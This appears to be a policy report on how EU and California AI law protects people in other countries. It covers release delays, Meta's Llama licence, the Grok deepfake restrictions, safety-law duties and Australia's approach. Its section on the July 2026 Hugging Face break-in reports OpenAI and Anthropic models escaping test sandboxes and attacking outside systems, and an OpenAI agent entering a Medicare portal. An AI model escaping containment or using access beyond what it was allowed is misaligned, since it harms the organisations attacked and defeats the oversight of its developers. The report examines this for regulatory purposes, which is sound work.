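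*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), has the best count of models delayed or withheld there. It covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It identifies models that reached the EU or Britain later than the United States, or never, and gives the most likely reason, judged from public sources.

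The companies delayed or never released 11% of the models in the EU and 7% in Britain, or about 41 and 26 models. The researchers examined the causes of 68 cases, close to the sum of those two figures, so a model delayed or withheld in both places probably counts twice. They tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. Nine had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, weak support for local languages or an unfinished product.

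Meta held back the most, with about 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU and 15% in Britain. Few of the delays involved the best model of the day. Britain never waited for the model that ranked highest on the research group Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The EU waited 71 days for the chatbot web app of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in 2024, while that model ranked first. But Anthropic opened its developer service in Europe at the same time as in the United States, so European programmers could build on the model from the first day.

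Delays have become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies withheld a publicly released model from the EU or Britain, although OpenAI and Anthropic gave some specialised models only to selected organisations. The researchers suggest that American national security policy may now be a bigger obstacle for Europeans than European regulation, since US export controls led Anthropic to pull two models.

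These figures show that frontier developers do restrict models by location, but not how much a country that relies on foreign regulation loses as a result. They record when a model became available, so a model released in Paris and San Francisco on the same day counts as having no delay even if its filters differed between the two cities. The study also leaves out Apple, Microsoft and xAI. It compares only the EU and Britain with the United States, so it doesn't show whether people in Kenya or New Zealand got the European or the American version of a model.

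### Similar laws, different regulators

Data protection law appears to have caused most of the regulatory delays, especially through its limits on training with personal data. Companies seem to have had more trouble releasing models that handle images, audio and live video than text-only models. This fits that explanation, because a photograph or voice recording can identify someone even without a name.

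The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act, or any law other than the GDPR, had delayed a model. But the period they studied made that result more likely. The GDPR took effect a few days before the period began, so the study covers eight years of data protection enforcement. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models applied only from August 2025, and the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, so the study covers no enforcement of those rules. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the researchers cautioned that enforcing the Act could create new barriers.

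The difference between the EU and Britain is more informative, because Britain kept the GDPR's main rules when it left the EU. Developers withheld less from Britain, even though it has about 70 million people to the EU's 450 million, so they weren't simply skipping small markets. The researchers attribute the difference to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and to European regulators taking longer to explain how the law applies to language models. Language support may account for a little of the gap, since the EU has 24 official languages.

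Nearly identical laws had different effects in this comparison, so a country that relies on foreign regulation depends on how the foreign regulator behaves as well as on what the foreign legislature wrote. Stricter enforcement also did not necessarily improve the product that everyone else received, because a developer that withholds a model from Europe has no need to change the version it sells elsewhere.

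Laxer European regulation is one possible explanation for the decline in delays, and the researchers offer two others. The companies were turning from research groups into businesses, with lawyers to handle compliance and more reason to sell widely. Regulators also clarified the law, as the EU's national authorities did in their December 2024 opinion on training AI with personal data.

### Late features and the charge of politics

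Companies also withhold individual features. When CEPA, a think tank, ran the same Google search in Brussels and Washington in late 2024, the Washington results opened with an AI-written summary, while the Brussels results showed ten ordinary links. Google was then rolling out these summaries in more than 100 countries, but not in Europe. Fortune (2025) listed delays to products from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and OpenAI. Observers have blamed several laws.

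| Product | Law that observers blamed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot, 2023 | GDPR | Google postponed the launch after the Irish regulator raised concerns |
| Apple Intelligence, 2024 | Digital Markets Act | English-language Mac users in the EU got it first, with iPhones and iPads to follow in April 2025 |
| ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, 2024 | AI Act | OpenAI released it in Europe after a delay |
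| OpenAI's video generator Sora, 2024 | No single law | Still missing from the EU and Britain in January 2025 |

The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, requires Apple to let rival products work with its own, which Apple said would put users' privacy and security at risk. OpenAI delayed the European release of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. The AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and it was unclear how the ban applied to a model that can pick up feelings from someone's voice. Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, connected the delay with the AI Act, whereas the GovAI researchers found no strong evidence that the Act had held back any model. OpenAI released the feature in Europe before the ban began to apply in February 2025, so the Act at most made OpenAI hesitate.

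Strict rules can delay protective features too. Taylor Wessing quotes a Meta vice president who complained that European regulation sometimes slows the launch of "safety and integrity tools". Europeans may therefore lack safeguards already available in countries with weaker laws.

CEPA reports that many European policymakers suspect the companies of delaying products to make a political point and undermine the new rules. The companies say they are being cautious while the law is unclear.

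Meta gave the policymakers some grounds for suspicion. In September 2024 it drafted an open letter that more than 50 companies signed, including Ericsson and Spotify. They told the EU to choose between modernising the GDPR and watching the rest of the world build on technology that Europeans could not have. A company that withholds a product and then cites its absence as a reason to change the law has an interest in keeping it unavailable. GovAI's method cannot rule out this motive, because public sources on product delays often include the company's own explanation.

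But the legal risk was real, since the Irish regulator objected to Bard and got Meta to pause its training plan. That plan could explain Meta's high rate of delays without a political motive, because it exposed Meta to data protection law more than its rivals. The timing also counts against the political theory. Companies were still pressing for looser rules in 2026, yet the four developers withheld no public model from Europe in the first five months of that year. Legal caution probably explains most delays, though this is most doubtful for Meta, and companies then found the delays useful in arguments about the law.

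The delays affect the lead regulator, whatever the motive. Věra Jourová, the European commissioner who led work on the GDPR, was willing to let Europeans wait a few months, or half a year, for products that did people good. Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* reports that John Lidiard, one of the study's researchers, said policymakers should take delays into account when they design AI rules. It also reports that the European Parliament is considering the Digital Omnibus, a package intended to make the data rules more workable for AI developers. The Omnibus could therefore weaken protection in relying countries too, as withholding did in the three-country model, though clearer rules might also end delays without weakening protection.

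### Meta's Llama licence

In July 2024 Meta said it would keep its future multimodal models, which work with images, audio or video as well as text, out of the EU. It blamed the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Europeans could still use Llama 3.1, a family of text-only models that Meta had just released.

Meta lets people download its Llama models and run them on their own computers, so it put its EU exclusion in the licence. Under the Llama 4 terms, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces, individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there get no rights to the multimodal models. The same clause appears in the Llama 3.2 and 3.3 terms, and it exempts end users of products that contain the models.

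This exemption has odd results, which Meta describes in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*. A company in Ohio may build an app that reads receipts with Llama 4 and sell it in Lyon, but a start-up in Lyon may not build the same app. The Ohio company may even employ engineers in Lyon to write it, but those engineers would have no licence to use the model at home for personal projects.

The clause restricts European developers much more than European users. It does little to protect Europeans from whatever the regulators objected to, since the model can still reach them inside an American product. It also does nothing for a country that relies on European regulation, because Meta did not alter the model to satisfy European law and developers in Jakarta received the same model as developers in Ohio.

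Observers disagree about which law led Meta to withhold its multimodal Llama models from the EU. IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* suggests the AI Act, with its transparency and compliance requirements. *Meta restricts multimodal models in the European Union due to privacy concerns*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes the decision to Meta's fear of penalties under privacy law, after regulators objected to its use of Facebook and Instagram data. Privacy law is the better explanation because the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models also cover text models, which Meta kept offering in Europe. Meta also announced the exclusion a year before those rules began to apply.

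### Grok's two restrictions

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse that users generated and spread on the platform. Several governments banned Grok or issued warnings.

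X responded on 14 January 2026 with two restrictions on Grok. In the statement DW quotes, X said it had stopped the Grok account, for all users, from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing, with no mention of location. It then said it would block people from generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". Many people took the measures to be a single geofence. Kurtenbach (2026), for example, in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, reported for the Associated Press that Grok would stop the editing wherever it was against the law.

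Under these terms, someone in a country with no relevant law could no longer ask the Grok account to undress a person in an existing photograph, but could still ask for a new picture of that person in underwear. The editing ban is an example of spillover, since it applied everywhere after pressure from some governments. The ban on generating images is geofenced and leaves out countries that have not legislated.

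Under X's wording, such countries do have a remedy far cheaper than the full regime in the three-country model. If X kept its promise, a parliament could get the restriction by making the images illegal, without a testing laboratory or AI specialists. But X decides which laws count, and a law against intimate images may not cover an image of someone in a bikini. A small country without a capable regulator would also struggle to check whether X had switched the restriction on.

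The restrictions did not fully work. TechSpot notes that X's first attempt, which limited image editing to paying users, applied only to public replies to the chatbot. Anyone could still use the tool on the desktop site or by pressing on an image in the app. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found explicit images still on the service, despite the January pledge. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented.

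Regulators continued to act after the January measures. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, had opened an investigation two days before the announcement. It called the changes a "welcome development" but continued investigating, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It is examining whether X assessed the risks of Grok before adding it to the network, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Britain's data protection regulator followed on 3 February.

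By early December 2026, none of the three had announced a penalty. In October, Ofcom narrowed the British case to illegal content after X fixed a fault in its age checks (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It had not yet issued a provisional finding. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to block the site in Britain. But its powers cover what people share on X. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, it cannot investigate the separate Grok service for producing illegal images, because British law does not cover that kind of image generation.

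The European case is also undecided. Vergnolle notes that the American government is pressing the EU to weaken its enforcement of the Digital Services Act. The Act already obliged X to report each year on the risks its service creates. None of X's three reports assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse images as a low risk. Vergnolle thinks that if regulators cannot secure serious consequences over content this plainly illegal, they are unlikely to do better with disputed harms such as disinformation.

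Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Developers must include adequate safeguards before they put a system on the EU market (Kitson 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). This goes further than a duty to remove images after someone posts them. But, like the filter in the earlier Lyon hospital example, a safeguard that applies only in Europe would not protect a woman in Dublin from someone who uses the tool elsewhere.

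### What it costs to divide the market

A developer facing a new European rule can apply the required safeguard everywhere, apply it only in Europe, or keep the product out of Europe. Suppose a new image feature would earn $60 million a year in Europe and $240 million elsewhere. The safeguard costs $10 million to build and reduces revenue by 5% wherever it applies, and running two versions costs another $5 million.

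The developer also has to allow for a fine if regulators decide that the safeguard is not enough. Under the GDPR, a company with $10 billion in turnover can be fined up to $400 million. A 15% chance of the maximum fine is an expected loss of $60 million, and a 3% chance is an expected loss of $12 million.

| Choice | Profit if the law is unclear ($60 million expected fine) | Profit if the law is clearer ($12 million expected fine) |
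|---|---|---|
| Safeguard everywhere | $215 million | $263 million |
| Safeguard only in Europe | $222 million | $270 million |
| No release in Europe | $240 million | $240 million |

While the law is unclear, the developer does best to withhold the feature from Europe. Once regulators explain what they want, it releases the feature there with the safeguard. This matches the GovAI study, in which delays fell as the law became clearer. But people in a relying country get the version without the safeguard both before and after the European release. They would get the safer version only if running two versions cost more than $12 million, the revenue the developer would lose by applying the safeguard outside Europe.

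Developers can often cheaply keep two versions of a service that runs on their own computers. The service can estimate a user's location from the internet connection and switch a feature off, as Google did with its search summaries. Users can disguise their location, but the developer mainly needs to satisfy the regulator. Finding every route to the feature is harder, as X discovered with its desktop site and its app. Delay also costs companies money, which gives them a reason to come back. CEPA expected most of them to find Europe too lucrative to ignore.

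Withholding a model from a country is harder when its weights can be downloaded, because the developer loses control of the model once someone has a copy. When Meta released the multimodal Llama 3.2 models, Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* found that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, refused downloads from inside the EU. The block stopped some people whom the licence allowed to use the models, such as a Canadian visiting Amsterdam, and missed some whom the licence excluded, such as a Dutch programmer on holiday in Toronto. Anyone with a copy could also send it across the border.

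A developer that trained a safeguard into an open model's weights for Europe alone would have to publish a second model without it, which Europeans could find and use. Selling a safer version only in Europe is therefore barely possible, so the developer must choose between releasing one version everywhere and releasing nothing in Europe. In the example, it would withhold the model from Europe while the law was unclear, then release the safeguarded version everywhere once the law was clearer, because $263 million is more than $240 million. Open models could thus spread European safeguards abroad more reliably than chatbots do, but the safeguards would last only until someone altered the model.

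## What EU and California safety law gives people elsewhere

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 regulate, among other things, how developers test new models for dangerous abilities and protect them from theft. Meta and X decided which countries would get their image tools after building the underlying models, but testing and security are harder to divide by country. People elsewhere may therefore gain more from rules on testing and security than from rules about what a chatbot shows its users.

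### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A developer that sells such a model in the EU must document it, give technical information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Models already on the market by then generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

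Developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, have four further duties. They must test the model (partly by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour), assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add models below that threshold. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists the harms, including biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control.

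A Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. A developer that signs it writes a safety framework and gives the full text to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules. Before releasing a new model in the EU, it also sends the office a report on the risks it looked for, what its tests found and why it thinks the model is safe enough to release. The developer publishes summaries of both documents only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

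Signing the Code is voluntary. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta must still comply with the Act and show its compliance some other way, but outsiders cannot count on it for summaries that only the Code asks for.

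The EU has postponed other parts of the Act. Certain organisations that use AI for sensitive decisions, such as hiring or lending, were due to start assessing its effect on people's rights in August 2026. That duty now starts on 2 December 2027, Uuk reports. The delay hardly affects countries that rely on the Act from outside the EU, because a European employer's assessment does little for a job applicant in Nairobi.

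### What California requires

SB 53 is shorter and relies more on public disclosure. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Developers of these models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new model. The framework must explain how the company deals with catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, but the law sets no minimum level of safety for a model.

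A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

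*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes by the think tank CSIS, found that all nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess risks and take measures to reduce them. The European rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law. CSIS also found that the strictest American proposals failed. California dropped a requirement for outside evaluation from SB 53 before passing it, so developers only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, while Illinois made outside evaluation compulsory.

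### What reaches people abroad

| Duty | EU | California | What people elsewhere receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full text to the AI Office, public summary where useful | Published, with redactions | Whatever is public |
| Report on each new model | Full report to the AI Office, public summary where useful | Published at release | Whatever is public |
| Incident reports | Confidential, to the AI Office | Confidential, with an anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Only the yearly summary |
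| Risks from internal use | Disputed | Confidential summaries | No information |
| Testing and reducing risks | Required | Developer must follow its own framework | A safer model, if the developer changes the version it sells everywhere |
| Protecting the weights | Required | Developer must describe its protection and follow it | Nearly the full benefit |

Published documents are useful abroad only if somebody there can tell a thorough risk assessment from a thin one. A small government could hire two or three people to do this at a tiny fraction of the cost of a testing laboratory.

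SB 53, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, lets California's attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. It does not mention foreign governments, and it exempts the reports from the state's public records law. A yearly summary, starting in 2027, will combine the incidents and leave out names, so a foreign health ministry could learn that a model had failed without knowing whether its own hospitals use that model.

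The AI Act offers regulators outside the EU more, because Article 78 allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with those that have signed an agreement to protect it. A country relying on foreign regulation could therefore ask for such an agreement, which would cost far less than a regime of its own. It would probably get more information if it offered something in return, such as reports of failures in a language the AI Office cannot test.

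On paper, California accepts incident reports from abroad. The law requires the Office of Emergency Services to let "a member of the public" report an incident, and does not limit this to Californians. But the office doesn't have to review reports from the public, only those from developers.

A confidential report can also protect people who never see it. If an incident report leads the AI Office to make a developer fix the one model it offers worldwide, a nurse in a small country gets the repaired version too, though she can't check that the fix was made.

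The three-country model gives a rough estimate of this. Suppose the middle country's benefit of 40 consists of 16 from safer and better secured models and 8 each from published documents, incident reports, and filters on the finished product. The country receives the full benefit of the safer models, half the benefit of the documents, and none from the incident reports or filters. It gets 16 + 4 = 20, a spillover of one half, and should keep relying on foreign regulation. If the lead regulators enforce only half of what their laws promise, the country gets 10, a spillover of one quarter, at which its own regime would just break even.

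### Why rules on training travel

A developer usually trains a model once and sells it in many countries. Suppose training costs $500 million, and European law adds $25 million for extra tests, better security and changes to the model. Training a second model without those changes would cost another $500 million, so the developer would not do it just to save $25 million. It either makes the changes for everyone or stays out of Europe. This is the "early forking" problem that Siegmann and Anderljung described.

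Developers can more easily limit compliance to one region when a rule covers whose data they may train on, as Meta did with its objection form for Europeans. They can also meet part of the duty to reduce risks by adding filters to the finished product. For harms that affect only the user, such as those from bad medical advice, European law gives developers little reason to run the filters outside Europe.

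A developer can avoid the European duties altogether by keeping a model off the EU market, and people in other countries may then buy a model that has never faced a European requirement. Using a model internally is a less visible way to avoid them, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A developer could use a powerful model to write its code and run its experiments for months before selling it, or never sell it. One of the Act's recitals, which help courts interpret the law but create no duties, says the rules should always cover models with systemic risk, but it is unclear how far that narrows the exemption.

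California's law is harder to escape than the EU's, because its duties fall on the company that trained the model, wherever it sells the product. OpenAI would still have to report incidents if it withheld a model from Californians, and the summaries on internal use cover models that nobody outside the company has used. The EU's law gives countries that rely on it more demanding requirements and bigger fines than California's does.

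### How far companies and governments have followed

Siegmann and Anderljung forecast a partial Brussels effect for AI in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and the EU later had to rework the AI Act to cover similar models. Brookings also expected a limited effect before the Act passed, and explained which systems companies can easily split into European and non-European versions. LinkedIn's recommendations draw on a single worldwide network of users, so separate European rules would be awkward to apply. A firm that builds CV-screening software for individual employers already makes a different model for each client, so it can do the costly checks only for European clients.

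The main evidence on what companies have done since is the Thomson Reuters Foundation's analysis of disclosures by 2,973 companies worldwide. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that 47% of the companies citing the Act are headquartered outside the EU. The foundation calls this a Brussels effect that is visible but not yet broad.

The effect looks smaller across the whole sample. Only 13% of the companies, or about 386, have a formal AI governance framework. Of those, 53% (about 205) refer to the EU AI Act, and 47% of that group (about 96) are based outside the EU. That is roughly one company in 30 across the sample. About a third of the 96 are American, and nearly 40% are technology firms.

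Hajdari treats the non-European companies as not legally bound by the Act. But the Act applies to a company in Ohio that sells an AI system in Lyon, so many of these firms may be describing rules they have to obey. Citing the Act also shows little about how a company treats its customers in other countries. For years, companies mentioned the GDPR in their privacy policies while reserving some of its rights for Europeans. Non-EU companies citing the Act did better than EU companies on basics such as board oversight and having an AI plan. This may be the most useful finding for a country relying on foreign regulation, because these practices probably affect the whole company.

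Few governments have copied the EU AI Act. Bologa found in a CEPA article that Peru had passed two laws that resemble it, though analysts doubted that anyone would enforce them. Canada and Brazil had drafted similar bills but not enacted them. South Korea's law borrows the Act's language of risk and transparency, but it only requires developers of high-impact systems to file a risk review, and outside certification is optional. Its fines are capped at 30 million won (about €21,000), while fines in Europe can reach 7% of worldwide turnover.

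Bologa gives several reasons why other governments may be less likely to copy the AI Act than the GDPR. The Act combines product safety, fundamental rights and voluntary codes in a way that even European lawyers find hard to follow. It came before international agreements on AI, and it makes companies pay for compliance before they sell anything. The GDPR also had the data transfer test, which cost a country's exporters money if the country's law fell short. The AI Act has no comparable penalty for countries that don't copy it.

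American states have copied California instead. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues credit SB 53 with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws. A law that requires companies to publish what they already write is easier to pass, and it suits states that don't want to drive developers away. A country relying on these laws gets more documents to read but few additional tests, apart from the outside evaluations in Illinois.

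Bologa thought a single widely reported failure might persuade other governments to adopt the European model. A serious failure in July 2026 showed how little EU and California law required in such a case.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The model-sharing site Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had found and stopped an intrusion. OpenAI disclosed days later that its own models were responsible. They had escaped the test environment while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack, and had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic later disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

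California did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes safety evaluations of this kind. State officials agreed that the case fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

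The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since developers test models by provoking dangerous behaviour, and treating every bad result as an emergency would discourage testing. But the law as written does not distinguish harm within a test from harm outside it, such as when a model breaks into another company's computers. The threshold is also very high for cyberattacks, because a model could copy a million patients' records without injuring anyone.

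KQED points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have admitted such failures, and that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers does not prove they had none. If foreign governments see only what companies choose to publish, they may think worst of the developers that disclose the most.

OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in, and JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic informed EU officials about its own case. Whether European law required these reports is unsettled. A lawyer can doubt both that the Act applied during a test and that a break-in at a software company counts as a serious incident.

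The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An intrusion that the victim stops quickly does not obviously fit. The Code helps the Commission because signatories agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days. OpenAI signed it, but a developer that had not could argue that the Act's narrower definition does not cover such an intrusion.

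The larger disagreement is over whether the Act covers testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it very clearly does not apply to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that its developer had put into service. A Commission official replied that the AI Office would not enforce the law during testing, but could act if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes both, and notes that the break-in affected Hugging Face's European customers.

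Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that OpenAI had to report this break-in but that developers may not have to report future ones. OpenAI attributed the break-in to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it had not released. A developer's duties have already begun for a model on sale in Europe, but a duty to report an escape by unreleased models alone would depend on the Commission's wider reading.

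That wider reading would still leave out countries that rely on foreign regulation. The Commission's argument depends on an effect in the EU, so an escape that harmed only a hospital in Nairobi would fall outside the Act. This matters in practice for Australia, where an OpenAI agent got into a government Medicare portal in June.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter, a year after lobbying against it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development and a rule that developers monitor models for serious incidents, such as break-ins, during training and testing.

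Much of the benefit of a California law requiring monitoring in AI laboratories would go to people elsewhere. Monitoring in a San Francisco laboratory protects anyone whose computers an escaped model might reach, and a developer could hardly limit that protection to Californians. The law would also be expensive. OpenAI said that its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so California would be imposing costs on its local industry to benefit people everywhere. The three-country model predicts that a legislature that considers only its own residents will require too little monitoring.

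Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the request might protect OpenAI from competition, because smaller developers would struggle to pay for the staff and technology. OpenAI made the same point against state regulation in 2025, writing that young companies often cannot absorb such costs as large firms can. But Kimura also accepted that the protections may be necessary. A revenue threshold like the one in SB 53 would spare most start-ups, although it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

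Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, initially told KQED that he thought the law was strong. By September he was saying that Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier, stricter bill instead of vetoing it in 2024. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. For countries that rely on California's law, this is the most important reform to follow, though it would help them more if the state could share the reports abroad.

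### Enforcement up to December 2026

Until August 2026 the AI Office could only talk to developers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August the office has been able to demand documents, examine models and restrict their sale, and that the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined as much as €300 million. California's attorney general can seek at most $1 million for each violation of SB 53.

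The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the riskiest models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

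By October the AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins because it had found the documents they volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the office was asking about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that one question was whether developers run models in environments the models cannot escape. In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

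Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Officials may argue that the break-ins reveal a failure to assess risks during internal research, which would directly test the limits of the Act's exemption for testing.

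The EU AI Office has only 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, the signatories object that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own reports, and they ask for the means to check claims about computing power and test results. Countries that rely on EU enforcement have the same interest in those checks as Europeans do, but they have no vote on the office's budget.

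American pressure could also weaken enforcement. Tech Policy Press notes that the Trump administration's criticism of the EU's digital rules is growing, after Brussels announced an €890 million fine for Google under its competition law for platforms. If the EU softened its treatment of OpenAI to avoid a trade dispute, people in countries outside that dispute would lose protection too.

Other laws have so far filled part of the gap in California. A legal nonprofit sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in violated the state's computer crime law. OpenAI called the case completely without merit. Bot Mutiny reports that on 14 October the US consumer protection agency demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

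Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may also let developers comply with a federal reporting rule instead of the state's, if the federal rule is at least as strict. The office must withdraw this option if the federal standard falls below the state's.

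## Australia: shelved guardrails and the Medicare breach

Australia proposed binding rules for AI developers in 2024, shelved them in 2025 and announced stricter ones in November 2026. In between, an OpenAI agent got into a government health data portal, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about it for three months. Californian and European safety laws applied to OpenAI by then, so the case tests how well those laws protect a country without its own.

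### The guardrails of 2024

In *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings and asked how they should apply to general-purpose models. Developers and the businesses using their models would have had to test their systems, be open with users and authorities about how those systems worked, and be accountable for the risks. The government could have imposed the guardrails by adapting existing laws, passing a framework law, or passing an Australian AI Act.

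The department wrote that consultations had shown the current system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. Australia had rules on how companies develop gene and nuclear technology but few on how they develop AI. Most respondents to an earlier consultation thought voluntary principles were no longer enough in high-risk settings.

Officials discussed foreign law mainly as something to match. The guardrails would bring Australia closer to the EU and to what Canada and Britain were then proposing, which would spare Australian exporters some of the burden of meeting different rules and help attract foreign investment. Officials also wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom" in which lax rules fail to make systems safe at home or overseas, whereas a government set on free-riding would have had no reason to care about safety overseas.

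*Keep Australians safe*, the safety chapter of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' National AI Plan of December 2025, does not mention the ten guardrails. It instead bases AI regulation on existing law, and each regulator handles AI in its own field, such as medical devices or consumer protection. A new AI Safety Institute would monitor and test advanced models, share its findings and advise the regulators, but the chapter does not describe any power to demand models or incident reports from developers. The government said it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary.

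The Australian Government (2026) repeated this approach in its April reply to the Senate inquiry where Meta had admitted using Australians' posts to train AI.

### Caution more than free-riding

None of this meets the three tests of whether a government relies on foreign rules deliberately. The safety chapter does not even say that foreign rules will protect residents, which would be the weakest evidence. The closest statement is an ambition to align international frameworks with domestic ones, which the department justified on the grounds that it would reduce friction for business and support innovation. The department noted that countries might adopt diverging rules, but it did not ask which protections Australians might lose, as a government counting on foreign protection would have.

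The chapter also does not analyse what the AI Act or SB 53 does for Australians. It lists agreements with Singapore, Britain, South Korea and India, which it describes as covering research, standards, cyber security and market access. Those descriptions do not mention accepting foreign evaluations of AI models or seeing other regulators' incident reports.

The better explanation is caution. The department wanted to give businesses certainty and use the expertise regulators already had. Ministers also wanted AI companies to invest in Australia, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later said the country could lose that investment altogether if it tried to legislate for every risk. In McConnell and 't Hart's terms, this looks like calculated inaction, although the government was weighing investment rather than how much protection foreign regulation would provide.

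There is less evidence that lobbying led the government to drop the guardrails. Startup Daily reported that OpenAI had hired a lobbying firm in Australia and sent senior executives to discuss data centre deals. That shows the company wanted something from the government, but it doesn't connect OpenAI with the decision.

Australia was not purely a free-rider, because it also contributed to international work on AI safety. It joined the international network of AI safety institutes, whose members test advanced models together and share the results, and it contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*. This took much less effort than running a full regulatory regime.

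The three-country model would have supported the same decision, since it implies that a middle-sized country should not set up its own regime if it gets half of a leader's protection without one. The reasons for the decision still matter, because a government that had worked out which protections it was getting from California and Brussels would also have known that prompt news of incidents was not among them.

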